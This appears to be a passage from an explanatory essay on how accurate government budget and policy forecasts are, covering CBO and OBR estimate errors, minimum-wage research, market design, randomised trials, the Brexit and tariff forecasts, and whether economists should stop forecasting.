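The transport estimate was about 1 percent too high. Congress had fixed the amount, so CBO mainly had to judge how quickly the money would be spent, and its estimate was close in every year. The estimate for the whole stimulus was 6.5 percent below the actual cost. The overrun came from unemployment benefits, food aid and tax credits. These cost more when the economy is weak, and the recovery was weaker than CBO had expected. The rest of the spending was slightly below the estimate.

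CBO's $199 billion estimate for emergency unemployment benefits was less than 5 percent too low, even though it depended on the number of people out of work, which economists forecast badly in recessions. But the $199 billion is the sum of 12 estimates, one for each law that created, expanded or extended the programme, and CBO could use newer figures each time. A single estimate of the whole cost made in 2008 would probably have been much worse.

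The largest error was for Part D, the prescription drug benefit that Congress added to Medicare in 2003. It cost 35 percent less than CBO had estimated, and the White House had expected it to cost even more than CBO did. CBO expected 87 percent of people on Medicare to enroll, but by 2012 only 73 percent had. The lower enrollment alone would reduce the cost by about 16 percent, roughly half the error. The cost per enrollee must also have been about 23 percent lower than CBO expected to account for the rest.

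CBO assumed that drug spending would keep growing unusually fast for most of the decade. Instead, growth slowed as patents on many popular drugs expired, patients switched to cheap generic copies, and few new brand-name drugs arrived. Real drug spending per person grew by 8 percent a year in 2000–05 and by 3 percent in 2006 and 2007. Mochoruk and Sheiner found little evidence that competition between the private insurers who run the benefit explained much of the shortfall.

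Mobile phone companies bid for licences to use radio frequencies in the spectrum auctions. Auctions under the 1997 law raised about a third less than CBO expected, and those under the 2005 law raised about 30 percent more. A licence is worth what companies expect to earn from it, so CBO was in effect predicting an asset price.

### Health insurance subsidies

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid and subsidised private insurance bought through new online marketplaces. CBO later compared the subsidies that it could identify separately in official records with its original estimate and with one from May 2013, after the Supreme Court had made the Medicaid expansion optional for states.

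| Estimate made in | Subsidies in 2014–15 | Subsidies in 2016 | Share of under-65s with insurance in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 14% too high | 43% too high | 92% |
| May 2013 | 14% too low | 29% too high | 89% |
| Outturn | | | 90% |

CBO was nearly right about the share of people who would have insurance, which had been only 83 percent in 2013. But that share includes everyone with insurance from an employer, more than half of people under 65, so a forecast of it can be right even when the forecast of subsidised people is wrong. CBO attributes the errors mostly to the economy and to how people and employers responded to the law. Premiums were also lower than CBO expected, and by April 2014 it had cut its estimate for a typical marketplace plan from $5,200 to $4,400 a year. Three more years of information reduced the error for 2016 only from 43 to 29 percent.

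Other forecasters did no better. CBO's 2010 estimate for 2014–15 was much more accurate than those of Medicare's actuaries, the RAND Corporation and the Lewin Group, a consultancy. Its error for 2016 was about the same as their average error.

Some critics say that CBO systematically underestimates what health reforms save. Mochoruk and Sheiner reviewed five laws and found that Medicare spent significantly less than CBO had projected after four of them. CBO clearly underestimated the effect of some of these laws, but in other cases health spending was slowing anyway. A CBO review found that spending on the main federal health programmes in 2010–20 was 9 percent below its 2010 projection, mostly because each beneficiary cost less than expected. Medicare spending per beneficiary grew by 6.6 percent a year from 1987 to 2005 but by only 2.2 percent a year from 2013 to 2019. CBO says that research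 has not fully explained the slowdown.

The fifth law, from 1988, covered very large medical bills and was to cover drug costs above an annual deductible. CBO first put the cost at $30.8 billion over five years, then raised it to $48 billion 15 months later. Its newest survey of drug spending dated from 1980, and it had assumed that spending had grown 10 percent a year since then. The next survey showed growth of 14 percent a year. After seven years, spending that grows at 14 percent is 28 percent higher than spending that grows at 10 percent.

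The deductible magnified the error. With a $600 deductible, for example, a $1,000 bill leaves $400 of insured costs. If the bill is 28 percent higher, the insured costs rise by 70 percent, to $680. CBO eventually doubled its estimate for the drug coverage. Congress repealed the law in 1989, so neither estimate can be compared with actual spending.

### The drug savings that became a cost

In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the act's three main provisions on drug prices would cut deficits by $129 billion over 2022–2031. In a letter of July 2026, CBO projected instead that the same provisions would increase deficits over those ten years.

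One provision has the government negotiate the prices of some of the drugs on which Medicare spends most, and CBO expected it to save $96 billion. Another makes manufacturers pay a rebate when their prices rise faster than inflation, and CBO expected it to save $63 billion. The third redesigned Part D. It capped what patients pay for drugs in a year, limited premium increases, and made insurers and manufacturers pay more of the bill for the most expensive patients. CBO expected this to cost $30 billion.

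CBO now thinks that the first two provisions have saved less than it estimated and that the redesign has cost far more, but it has not published a new figure for each. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates in *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign* a cost of $200 billion to $300 billion for the redesign and combined savings of $100 billion to $200 billion from the other two provisions. These figures are rough because CBO had called the redesign the leading cause of higher bids from insurers, and the committee assumed that this meant 50 to 80 percent of the extra cost from those bids.

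The negotiated prices are easier to check. According to Citeline's *Medicare Price Negotiation Will Disrupt Rebating In Part D*, CBO expected negotiation to cut the net price of the chosen drugs by about half on average. The investment bank Leerink (2025) reports that negotiation lowered net spending on the first ten drugs by 22 percent. Medicare's administrators estimate a 44 percent saving on the next fifteen, so CBO's assumption may prove closer in later rounds. Congress also restricted negotiation in 2025, which CBO could not have allowed for in 2022.

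The redesign cost more than CBO had estimated, largely because patients used more drugs. In 2026 a patient pays the first $615 of her drug costs and then a quarter of the rest, until she has paid $2,100. She reaches that limit when her drugs cost about $6,550, and any further drugs that year are free to her. CBO knew these rules but misjudged how patients would respond. The committee suggests that the old charges had done more to discourage patients from using expensive drugs than economists had believed.

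The government then had to pay almost all of the overrun, because the act holds premium increases to 6 percent a year until 2029. Premiums used to equal 25.5 percent of costs, so if drugs cost $400 more per enrollee than expected, enrollees would pay $102 and the government $298. Now the government pays nearly the whole $400. The committee cites an estimate that the limit on premium increases will cost about $20 billion in 2026 alone.

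Patients have gained from the change. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that enrollees without low-income subsidies spent 25 percent less of their own money in 2025 than in 2023, after inflation. Over the same period the programme's spending per enrollee rose by 30 percent.

MedPAC found that insurers' bids rose in 2025 mainly because the act had moved costs onto insurers. That shift raises the subsidies the government pays towards the bids but lowers what it pays directly for the most expensive patients, so higher bids alone don't show that CBO was wrong. But by October 2024, CBO expected the redesign to cost $10 billion to $20 billion more in 2025 than it had estimated, according to Axios (2024).

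Republican committee chairmen have blamed the act for $700 billion of extra deficits, in the House Budget Committee's *Chairmen Arrington, Guthrie, and Smith, React After CBO Confirms Democrats' Drug Pricing* (2026). That is roughly CBO's entire upward revision to the cost of Part D, including the effects of general inflation and new weight-loss drugs, which Medicare would have faced anyway.

The estimate could change sign because it was a small difference between large sums. The committee gives the example of a policy with $500 billion of costs and $490 billion of savings. A 2 percent error in either can roughly double the $10 billion net cost or eliminate it. Estimates for other versions of the redesign ranged from a saving of $50 billion to a cost of $30 billion, so nearly everyone expected the redesign to come close to paying for itself.

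### Errors in whole budgets

Each spring CBO also projects every part of the federal budget for the fiscal year that starts in October, and it can compare these projections directly with the actual results. CBO (2026) gives the average size of the errors as a percentage of the actual amount, using records that start in 1983 for taxes and in the 1990s for most spending. The last column shows the errors in the June 2024 projection for fiscal year 2025, where a minus sign means the projection was too low.

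| Item | Average error, percent | Error for 2025, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security (mainly state pensions) | 1 | 0 |
| Discretionary spending (voted by Congress each year) | 2 | 0 |
| Medicare | 3 | −5 |
| Payroll taxes | 3 | −1 |
| Medicaid | 4 | −10 |
| Individual income taxes | 8 | −6 |
| Customs duties | 9 | −61 |
| Net interest | 11 | 5 |
| Corporate income taxes | 18 | −9 |
| All revenues | 6 | −6 |
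| All spending | 3 | −2 |

Social Security is the easiest large item to project. The law sets the formula for each pension, and nearly everyone who will draw one next year is already at or near retirement age. CBO's projection for 2025 was $1 billion too low, on spending of $1,575 billion. The small error for discretionary spending is less impressive, because CBO calculates it after replacing its own funding assumption with the amount Congress voted, so it mainly reflects how well CBO predicts how quickly departments spend.

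Corporate tax revenue is hard to project because profit is what remains after costs. A firm with sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million makes $10 million. If its sales drop by 5 percent and its costs stay the same, its profit halves. In the 2009 recession, CBO's projection of corporate tax revenue was 119 percent too high.

The deficit is also the difference between two much larger sums. Federal revenue was $5.2 trillion in 2025 and spending was $7.0 trillion. If CBO overestimated revenue by its average error of 6 percent and underestimated spending by its average of 3 percent, the deficit would be about $520 billion larger than projected, or 29 percent of the actual $1.8 trillion. But the errors often offset each other. CBO's deficit projections have missed by an average of 1.1 percent of GDP, and about two-thirds were too high.

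### Tariffs and share prices in 2025

CBO projected $76 billion of customs duties for 2025, but the government collected $195 billion. CBO does not try to predict major changes in how a president uses existing powers, so its January 2025 projection assumed that the tariffs in force on 17 January would stay in place. President Trump began raising them in February, and CBO attributes nearly all of the 61 percent error to these increases. In 2026 the same rule led CBO to overestimate customs duties, after the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs.

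The 61 percent figure makes the error look smaller than it was, because CBO divides the error by the amount actually collected, which was more than two and a half times its projection. This method limits underestimates to 100 percent but sets no limit on overestimates, such as the 119 percent for corporate tax.

CBO's June 2024 projection of revenue was 6 percent too low, or 4 percent excluding customs duties. Most of the remaining error was in individual income tax, which brought in $163 billion more than expected. The economy explains only part of this, since GDP was just 2 percent higher than CBO had forecast. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth 30 percent more at the end of the fiscal year than when CBO prepared the forecast. CBO thinks this probably increased people's retirement income and their profits from selling assets.

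When share prices rise, taxable gains grow much faster. An investor who paid $80 for shares now worth $100 has a gain of $20. If the price rises by 30 percent to $130, her gain is $50, or two and a half times as large. So a budget forecaster has to predict share prices, which nobody can do reliably a year ahead. Payroll taxes, which depend on wages, were only 1 percent above the projection.

Errors in other parts of the income tax forecast happened to offset some of this. People earned $437 billion less in interest than CBO expected, and the tax authority let many Californians in disaster areas pay after the fiscal year ended. The government also paid less interest on its debt than forecast, because the rate on three-month Treasury bills averaged 4.2 percent instead of 4.8 percent.

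### Britain's borrowing in 2024–25

In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the British government would borrow £87 billion in 2024-25. It borrowed £152 billion. The OBR attributes almost all of the £65 billion gap to higher spending, which it breaks down roughly as follows.

| Reason spending was higher than forecast | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Policy decisions after March 2024 | 26 |
| Higher inflation, which raises payments on index-linked debt | 10 |
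| Higher interest rates, including losses on bonds held by the Bank of England | 7 |
| Forecasting differences | 19 |
| Changes in official classification | 1 |

The largest cause was the decision in the October 2024 Budget to give departments more money. The OBR has to base its forecasts on the government's stated plans, so this part of the gap is weak evidence about its forecasting skill. The £17 billion from inflation and interest rates was an error in the economic forecast, because inflation was still more persistent than the OBR expected.

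The remaining £19 billion is closer to ordinary forecasting error. The OBR expected departments to leave more of their capital budgets unspent than they did, and it underestimated local government spending and some grants. A few of these items made no difference to borrowing. For example, £3 billion was a notional subsidy to council housing that also counts as income for the public sector.

Total tax revenue came within £0.4 billion of a forecast of about £1,139 billion because large errors happened to offset each other. Higher earnings and prices added £20 billion, and weaknesses elsewhere took away about the same amount. Corporation tax alone came in £8.5 billion below the forecast, and income tax from self-employed people also fell short. Errors also offset each other in a scenario the OBR published in July 2020, early in the pandemic. It put borrowing in 2024–25 at £116 billion, which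 was closer to the outturn than the forecast made four years later was, because it underestimated both spending, by £216 billion, and revenue, by £180 billion.

Other forecasters missed by a similar amount. The OBR forecast borrowing of 3.0 percent of GDP, based on the latest GDP figures, and the average outside forecast was 3.4 percent, but actual borrowing was 5.2 percent. CBO excludes the effect of new laws when it measures its errors. Excluding policies announced after the OBR's forecast in the same way leaves an error of about £40 billion, or 1.4 percent of GDP, somewhat larger than CBO's average of 1.1 percent.

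### Where estimates hold up, and exceptions

Estimates tend to be accurate when rules and the number of people affected determine the amount, as with Social Security and the transport money in the stimulus. They tend to fail when the amount depends on prices, profits or people's choices, as with corporate tax, spectrum licences and Medicare's drug benefit. British welfare spending fits this pattern. The OBR's year-ahead forecast for 2024–25 was within £0.4 billion of actual spending of £315 billion, but its forecast a year earlier was £8 billion too low, mainly because higher inflation and earnings growth raised benefit rates.

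But several forecasts of how many people will receive a benefit have been badly wrong. In 2025 CBO's projection for Medicaid was 10 percent too low, partly because more people enrolled than it expected and partly because each cost more. Its projection for veterans' programmes was 11 percent too low because more veterans received benefits and the average benefit was larger. The 2003 estimate for Part D was also wrong partly because of its enrolment forecast. Most people start drawing a pension because of their age, which is known years ahead. For benefits that people must choose to apply for, or qualify for because of their income or health, the number of recipients depends partly on behaviour.

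Payroll taxes, by contrast, depend on pay, which is a price, yet CBO's average error for them is only 3 percent. Total wages seldom change abruptly from one year to the next, and they don't magnify changes in the economy as profits and capital gains do.

Estimates of sums set by rules can be wrong when governments change the rules. Customs duties are a rate applied to imports, and CBO's estimates of them were off by an average of 9 percent over four decades, before the president changed the rates. The British government sets departmental budgets, and its decision to raise them caused the largest part of the 2024–25 forecast error.

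Student loans break the pattern for another reason. Their "outturn" is itself a forecast of what borrowers will repay over many years. The American government records a loan's expected lifetime cost when it makes the loan, then revises the figure as its expectations change. CBO's projection for higher education in 2025 was $53 billion too low. CBO attributes most of the gap to officials recording $23 billion less in savings from a new law than it had estimated, and raising the estimated cost of older loans by $18 billion. CBO does not try to predict such revisions.

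The length of the forecast could also explain part of the pattern. CBO estimated the cost of Part D ten years ahead and of the 2022 drug provisions nine years ahead, whereas many of the accurate figures cover only a year or so. But the kind of item matters even one year ahead. The projections in CBO's table of budget items all cover that same short horizon, and their average errors still range from 1 percent for Social Security to 18 percent for corporate tax.

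## What else can economists usefully tell a government?

A cost estimate covers only what a law does to the public budget. Governments also ask what a policy will do to jobs, prices or health, and how to design it well. Economists can often answer these questions without forecasting the economy, by comparing people affected by a policy with similar people who are not.

### Comparison groups

Suppose a region raises its minimum wage, and employment there falls by 3 percent over the next year. The drop may be due to the higher wage or to a recession. If a similar region next door kept its old minimum and lost 2.5 percent of its jobs, the best estimate is that the policy reduced employment by 0.5 percent. This estimate doesn't require forecasting the recession, because it hit both regions.

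David Card and Alan Krueger did this in 1992, when New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the rise. The table shows the average number of workers per restaurant, counting part-timers as fractions.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
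| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.2 |

After New Jersey raised its minimum wage, its fast-food restaurants gained about 2.8 workers each relative to Pennsylvania's, although standard theory predicted a loss. But most of that gap came from a fall in Pennsylvania, so the estimate is right only if New Jersey would have had the same fall without the increase. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records and found that the increase had reduced employment. Card and Krueger then checked official records and found an effect close to zero. One pair of states can't settle the question, because anything else that affected jobs in only one of them gets counted as an effect of the policy. Economists now have many such comparisons to draw on.

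### Advice on the minimum wage

Researchers usually summarise the minimum wage's effect on jobs with the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in a group's employment for each 1 percent the minimum wage adds to the group's average pay. The Low Pay Commission's *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026) collects the main estimates. The National Living Wage is Britain's minimum wage for adults.

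| Source | Own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|
| OBR's assumption in 2015 | −0.4 |
| OBR's later assumption, for the 2024 target | −0.3 |
| Institute for Fiscal Studies, Britain before the pandemic | −0.17 |
| Median of 97 studies in nine countries | −0.15 |
| Median of those on teenagers | −0.21 |
| Median of those on the whole workforce | 0 |

Suppose a higher minimum wage adds 6 percent to the average pay of 1.5 million workers. With an elasticity of −0.4, employment in the group falls by 2.4 percent, or 36,000 jobs. With −0.15, it falls by 0.9 percent, or 13,500 jobs. The group's total pay rises in both cases, by about 3.5 percent in the first and 5 percent in the second. Either way, a minister has to weigh higher pay for many people against lost jobs for a much smaller number, so the estimates are useful even though they differ.

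In July 2015 the OBR used its assumption of −0.4 to predict that the new National Living Wage would reduce employment by about 60,000 by 2020, with a range of 20,000 to 110,000. It also forecast that total employment would grow from 31.1 million to 32 million. Total employment reached 33 million, so the forecast was wrong by 1 million, about 17 times the predicted effect of the policy. An effect of 60,000 jobs would be too small to detect in the national total, so researchers could look for it only by comparing places or workers that the new wage affected to different degrees. They found little evidence of job losses, and the OBR changed its assumption to a smaller effect.

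The Low Pay Commission thinks the unexpectedly strong demand for workers probably helped. If so, the effect of a minimum wage partly depends on conditions that nobody can forecast. Most of the studies also use data from before the pandemic, and among advanced economies only France and New Zealand have higher minimum wages relative to typical pay, so there is little evidence on what further rises would do. South Korea raised its minimum wage by 29 percent over 2018 and 2019, and the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, concluded that this slowed job growth.

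Newer research is also less settled than the medians suggest. One team found that California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers cut employment by about 3 percent, with an elasticity of −0.34, while another found that employment rose because fewer workers quit. Studies that count jobs can miss other harm. One team found that higher minimum wages in the United States led to more workplace injuries, possibly because employers made staff work harder.

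Britain uses this research to set exact minimum wage rates every autumn. The Low Pay Commission, an independent body that includes representatives of employers, workers and academics, recommends the rates to the government. Its *National Living Wage and National Minimum Wage Rates for 2026* (2025) recommended £12.71 an hour for adults and £10.85 for 18-to-20-year-olds, and the whole Commission agreed on the rates.

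The Low Pay Commission still has to forecast next year's pay, because the government wants the adult rate to be about two-thirds of median hourly pay. In spring 2026, its report *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026) projected that the 2027 rate would have to be £13.18, within a range of £13.02 to £13.34. *It's good to be flexible* (Cominetti, 2026) reports that new figures in October showed median pay had risen by 5.9 percent, which implied raising the adult rate by 5.7 percent, to about £13.43. That was above the Commission's range, even though the forecast was simple and looked only six months ahead.

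In 2025 the Commission had followed such a formula exactly, even though the pay figures were high partly because statisticians had changed their survey method. This time it could use its judgement. Other data showed pay rising by only 3.7 percent, and outside forecasters expected 3.3 percent in 2027, so it recommended £13.21, an increase of 3.9 percent. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases* (2026), the government accepted this and, because youth hiring was weak, paused its plan to raise the rate for younger workers to the adult level. Cominetti, of the Resolution Foundation think tank, supported the pause, writing that nobody can say for sure whether the minimum wage is to blame for falling youth employment and that the risk was not worth taking.

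Ministers had asked the Commission what economic conditions would justify a higher target. In June 2026 it declined to name any thresholds for growth or employment, because the evidence did not point to any and nobody could predict whether the economy would meet them years later. The Commission told ministers that the decision depended on how much risk of job losses they were willing to accept.

### Designing markets

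Economists can also design the rules of a market, often without needing a forecast. In a lecture published in 2002, the American economist Alvin Roth argued that market designers should work like engineers, using theory as a guide and then testing how well a design works when the details are awkward.

His main example was the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. Doctors and hospitals rank each other, and a computer then uses the rankings to match them.

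1. Each doctor applies to her first choice.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of posts, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected doctor applies to the next hospital on her list, which may drop someone it was keeping to make room for her.
4. The process stops when no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply.

The result is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the match they got. If a doctor prefers another hospital, she has already applied there, and it has filled its posts with people it prefers to her. But some doctors are married to each other and want jobs in the same town. If a hospital rejects the husband, his wife may have to give up her post, even though her hospital has already turned someone else away to offer it to her. In theory, a stable assignment may not exist when couples apply together.

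Roth and his colleagues could not solve this mathematically, so they ran a new procedure on the rankings from previous years. It found a stable result every time, and the order in which it handled applicants made little difference (Duflo, 2017, *The Economist as Plumber*). The procedure has also worked in practice.

Economists can also help governments design auctions, although they are bad at predicting what an auction will raise. In 2000 European governments sold licences for third-generation mobile phone networks. Britain, which the economist Paul Klemperer advised, had four existing operators and offered five licences, one of them reserved for a newcomer. Thirteen firms bid, and the auction raised £22.5 billion, about €650 per person and far more than the government had expected. The Netherlands used a similar auction three months later, but it had five existing operators for its five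 licences. Newcomers expected to lose, so few tried, and the auction raised about €170 per person. Fading enthusiasm for technology firms may explain part of the gap, but Germany sold its licences a few weeks after the Dutch, under different rules, and raised about €615 per person.

Klemperer's conclusion, which Duflo quotes, was that "good auction design is mostly good elementary economics". Attracting enough bidders mattered more than the advanced theory.

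### The economist as plumber

Esther Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics, thinks economists should go further than Roth's engineers and behave like plumbers, who install the machine, watch for leaks and adjust it. In Tangier, Morocco, a water company laid pipes to poor neighbourhoods and offered households interest-free loans to connect their homes. Fewer than 10 percent took one, largely because applicants had to take supporting documents to the municipal office. When researchers visited a random selection of households, photocopied their documents and delivered them to the office, 69 percent of those households took the loan.

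Choosing households or villages at random is the surest way to get a fair comparison group. Two large groups picked by lottery will be alike on average in income, health, honesty of local officials and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Indonesia did this with a programme that sells subsidised rice to 17.5 million poor households. Because local distribution was corrupt or careless, these households received only about a third of the subsidy due to them. In 378 villages chosen at random from 572, the government posted eligible households cards stating how much rice they were entitled to.

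Eligible households in those villages received 26 percent more subsidy than those in the other villages, even though the mailing raised the share who had a card by only 30 percentage points. The researchers also randomly varied the cards' design. The gain was larger when the card showed the official price and when the village posted a public list of beneficiaries, which made it harder for local leaders to overcharge. The government later sent cards to more than 60 million people.

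### Can economists predict the effect beforehand?

Trials are slow and expensive, so governments often ask an expert instead. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested how well that works. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and tried 18 ways of motivating them, including cash bonuses and comparisons with other workers. They showed 208 academic experts the results for three of these and asked them to predict the other 15.

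The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Averaging just five experts removed much of the error. Professors with more citations or higher rank did no better than others. Experts predicted the actual scores more accurately than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 versions from most to least effective. A government that only wants to know which of several letters will work best could ask a group of ordinary people.

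The effects of real policies are harder to predict than key-pressing, and forecasters tend to overestimate them. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* found that forecasters were also far too optimistic about an intervention that turned out to have no effect. Those who called themselves experts were the most reluctant to change their minds when told that it did not work.

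Language models now predict such results well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results, all of which were released after the models' training data ended. She measured effects in standard deviations so that results in different units could be compared. Half of 862 forecasts by the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. On a school test where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a miss of 0.8 points or less.

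Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecast that every effect would equal the average in the other papers. That is an out-of-sample R² of about 39 percent, whereas a good monthly predictor of stock market returns has one of about 0.5 percent. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, between 75 and 83 percent of results fell inside a range meant to contain 80 percent. The test covers only studies with detailed plans whose results Vivalt could match to a question, and these may be the easiest to predict.

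Social scientists do much worse when asked what will happen. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts* describes tournaments in which teams of researchers predicted monthly social trends for a year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or members of the public.

### Where economists agree

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of prominent American economists whether they agree with statements about policy. A government can quickly tell from the answers whether a question is settled or open. In 2012 only 2 percent of the panel agreed that limits on rent increases had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, and 81 percent disagreed. In 2018 none of them agreed that new tariffs on steel and aluminium would make Americans better off. In 2013 the panel was split on whether a federal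 minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 34 percent agreeing and 32 percent disagreeing.

Economists can also agree about a policy's effect but not about whether the policy was worth the cost. In 2012, 80 percent of the panel thought that the 2009 stimulus had lowered American unemployment by the end of 2010, but only 46 percent thought its benefits would exceed its costs.

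These judgements are mostly about direction, like Hayek's predictions of patterns. A panel that agrees can still be wrong. Its agreement deserves more weight when it rests on many comparisons, as with rent control, than when the policy has no close precedent.

### Effects that do not carry over

A good trial shows what a policy did in one place, but a government wants to know what it will do somewhere else or for everyone. Eva Vivalt compiled 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 kinds of development programme. Wiblin and Harris (2018) report in *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* that a typical result differed from the average of similar studies by almost 100 percent. If past programmes raised school attendance by 10 percentage points on average, the next one could easily raise it by 20 or not at all.

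Part of the problem is that trials don't happen in typical places. *The connection between varying treatment effects and the well-known optimism* (Gelman, 2015) discusses research by Hunt Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that the sites that volunteer for trials differ from others in ways related to how well the programme works. The organisation running a programme matters too. In Kenya, hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores by 0.18 standard deviations in schools where a charity ran the programme, but had no effect on scores where the government ran it.

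Expanding a policy can also change its effect. Suppose job coaching helps 100 people into work, but 60 of them take jobs that other applicants would have got. A small trial will show a gain of 100 jobs, because the 60 people who lose out are scattered among thousands outside the trial. A national scheme will add only 40 jobs for every 100 people it helps into work. Bruno Crépon and colleagues found this kind of displacement in a large French experiment. They could detect it only because they varied how many jobseekers in each town received help.

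### The Treasury and the Brexit vote

Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows what happens when economists have no comparison group. That May, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, predicted that a vote to leave would cause an immediate recession. It estimated that after two years GDP would be 3.6 percent lower than after a vote to remain, and about 500,000 more people would be unemployed. European Sources Online's *HM Treasury analysis* summarises the Treasury's harsher scenario, in which GDP would be 6 percent lower and 800,000 more people would be unemployed. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed the analysis and called the estimates reasonable.

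Britain voted to leave the EU, and the recession the Treasury had forecast did not happen. Unemployment fell from 4.9 percent at the time of the vote to 4.0 percent two years later. The Treasury was right that the pound would fall sharply and push up inflation. Some of its assumptions proved wrong, because the government waited nine months to begin the formal exit process and the Bank of England cut interest rates in August 2016. But a quarter-point cut could not have offset most of the loss the Treasury had forecast.

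The Treasury's estimate of the vote's effect on output was more accurate than its forecast of a recession. Benjamin Born and colleagues later compared Britain with a weighted average of other countries that had closely matched its growth before the vote. By the end of 2018, British output was between 1.7 and 2.5 percent below that average. If output would have grown by 4.5 percent over two years without the vote, a loss of 2 percent would still leave growth of about 2.5 percent, so Britain could lose that much output without having a recession.

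The Treasury had published a separate long-run analysis in April 2016, based on how much more countries trade with one another when they belong to the EU. It estimated that after 15 years GDP would be about 6.2 percent lower than if Britain stayed, assuming it left with a trade agreement like Canada's, and between 5.4 and 9.5 percent lower if it left without one. Britain eventually left with an agreement fairly close to Canada's.

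That estimate is still disputed. The OBR assumes that productivity will end up 4 percent lower than if Britain had stayed in the EU. In 2025 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the loss in GDP had already reached 6 to 8 percent, by comparing Britain with other countries, and British firms more exposed to the EU with those less exposed. Sceptics reply that Britain has grown about as fast as France and faster than Germany since 2016. The answer depends on which countries are used to estimate how Britain would have grown inside the EU, and the pandemic and the energy shock affected each country differently. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* (2022) pointed out that leaving the EU had no precedent and that the effects depended on negotiations still to come. It examined how the Treasury had produced its figures, but not the assumptions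 or results.

### The American tariffs of 2025

When President Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025, many economists expected higher inflation and some expected a recession. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel compared the outcome with these predictions in the Belfer Center's *Why didn't Trump's tariffs crash economy 2025*. Inflation was 2.7 percent both at the end of 2024 and in November 2025. Unemployment rose from 4.1 to 4.6 percent, and growth in the third quarter was strong. He concluded that the damage had so far been smaller than economists had predicted.

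The main reason was that the tariffs were smaller than the ones Trump had announced. Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Tariffs and Inflation* (2026), found that importers paid only about half the official rate because of exemptions, shipping delays and weak enforcement. Some importers avoided the tariffs by stocking up beforehand, which saved them up to $6.5 billion by May 2025, about 13 percent of the new tariff bill, according to an estimate Frankel cites in The Asset. American firms also absorbed much of the cost instead of raising prices at once.

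If imports make up 10 percent of consumer spending and the average tariff rises by 25 percentage points, consumer prices rise by about 2.5 percent when sellers pass on the whole cost. If the tariff rises by only 12 points and sellers pass on half the cost, prices rise by about 0.6 percent. A forecaster who expected the first outcome and got the second would have misjudged both what the government would do and how firms would respond.

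Alberto Cavallo and colleagues compared the shop prices of goods that faced tariffs with those of other goods, and estimated that the tariffs had raised consumer prices by about 0.7 percent by the autumn of 2025. Inflation was the same before and after the tariffs, but it would have fallen without them. Gopinath and Neiman found that foreign exporters hardly lowered their prices, so the importing country paid most of the tariffs, as most economists had predicted.

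In *Leprechauns, Effective Tariffs and Inflation*, Paul Krugman argues that much of what economists actually predicted, as opposed to what others claimed they had predicted, came true. He admits that he and almost all his colleagues overlooked how far importers would avoid the tariffs. His defence holds for economists who estimated how a given tariff would affect prices, but not for the banks that forecast a recession.

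Frankel expected much of the harm to arrive in 2026. The economy's performance since then can't by itself show whether he was right, because the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs in February and a war then drove up energy prices. Inflation may also be a poor measure of the harm. In one of two studies described in Axios' *Why the impact of tariffs may not be what you think* (2026), researchers found that tariffs have historically raised prices only briefly, and have even lowered inflation in the medium term, while doing more lasting damage to the economy.

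## Should economists give up forecasting?

Economists have done better at estimating the effects of a single policy than at predicting output, inflation or share prices. Some conclude that the profession should advise on policies and stop forecasting.

### The case for stopping

John Maynard Keynes ended *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) by hoping that people would come to think of economists as "humble, competent people, on a level with dentists". The journalist Tim Harford (2017), in *Why economists should be more like plumbers*, pointed out that dentists don't forecast how much a patient's teeth will decay over the next ten years. They tell the patient to floss and avoid fizzy drinks, and they treat problems as they appear.

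The American economist Scott Sumner argues that economists should design policies that prevent recessions, as civil engineers design bridges that don't collapse. Nobody wants engineers to predict when a bridge will fail, he wrote in *Do We Want Civil Engineers to Predict Bridge Failures?* on TheMoneyIllusion. In *The odd disappearance of the business cycle*, Sumner (2026) points to the failed American recession forecasts of 2022, 2023 and 2025, and asks forecasters to "just stop trying".

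The American economist John Cochrane distinguishes two kinds of prediction in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011). Economists can try to predict what will happen, such as next quarter's unemployment rate, or the effect of a policy, such as how much a trillion-dollar stimulus would add to GDP. He thinks most economists work on the effects of policies. Asking them about next quarter, he writes, is like asking a researcher who studies the physics of tornadoes whether it will rain at the weekend.

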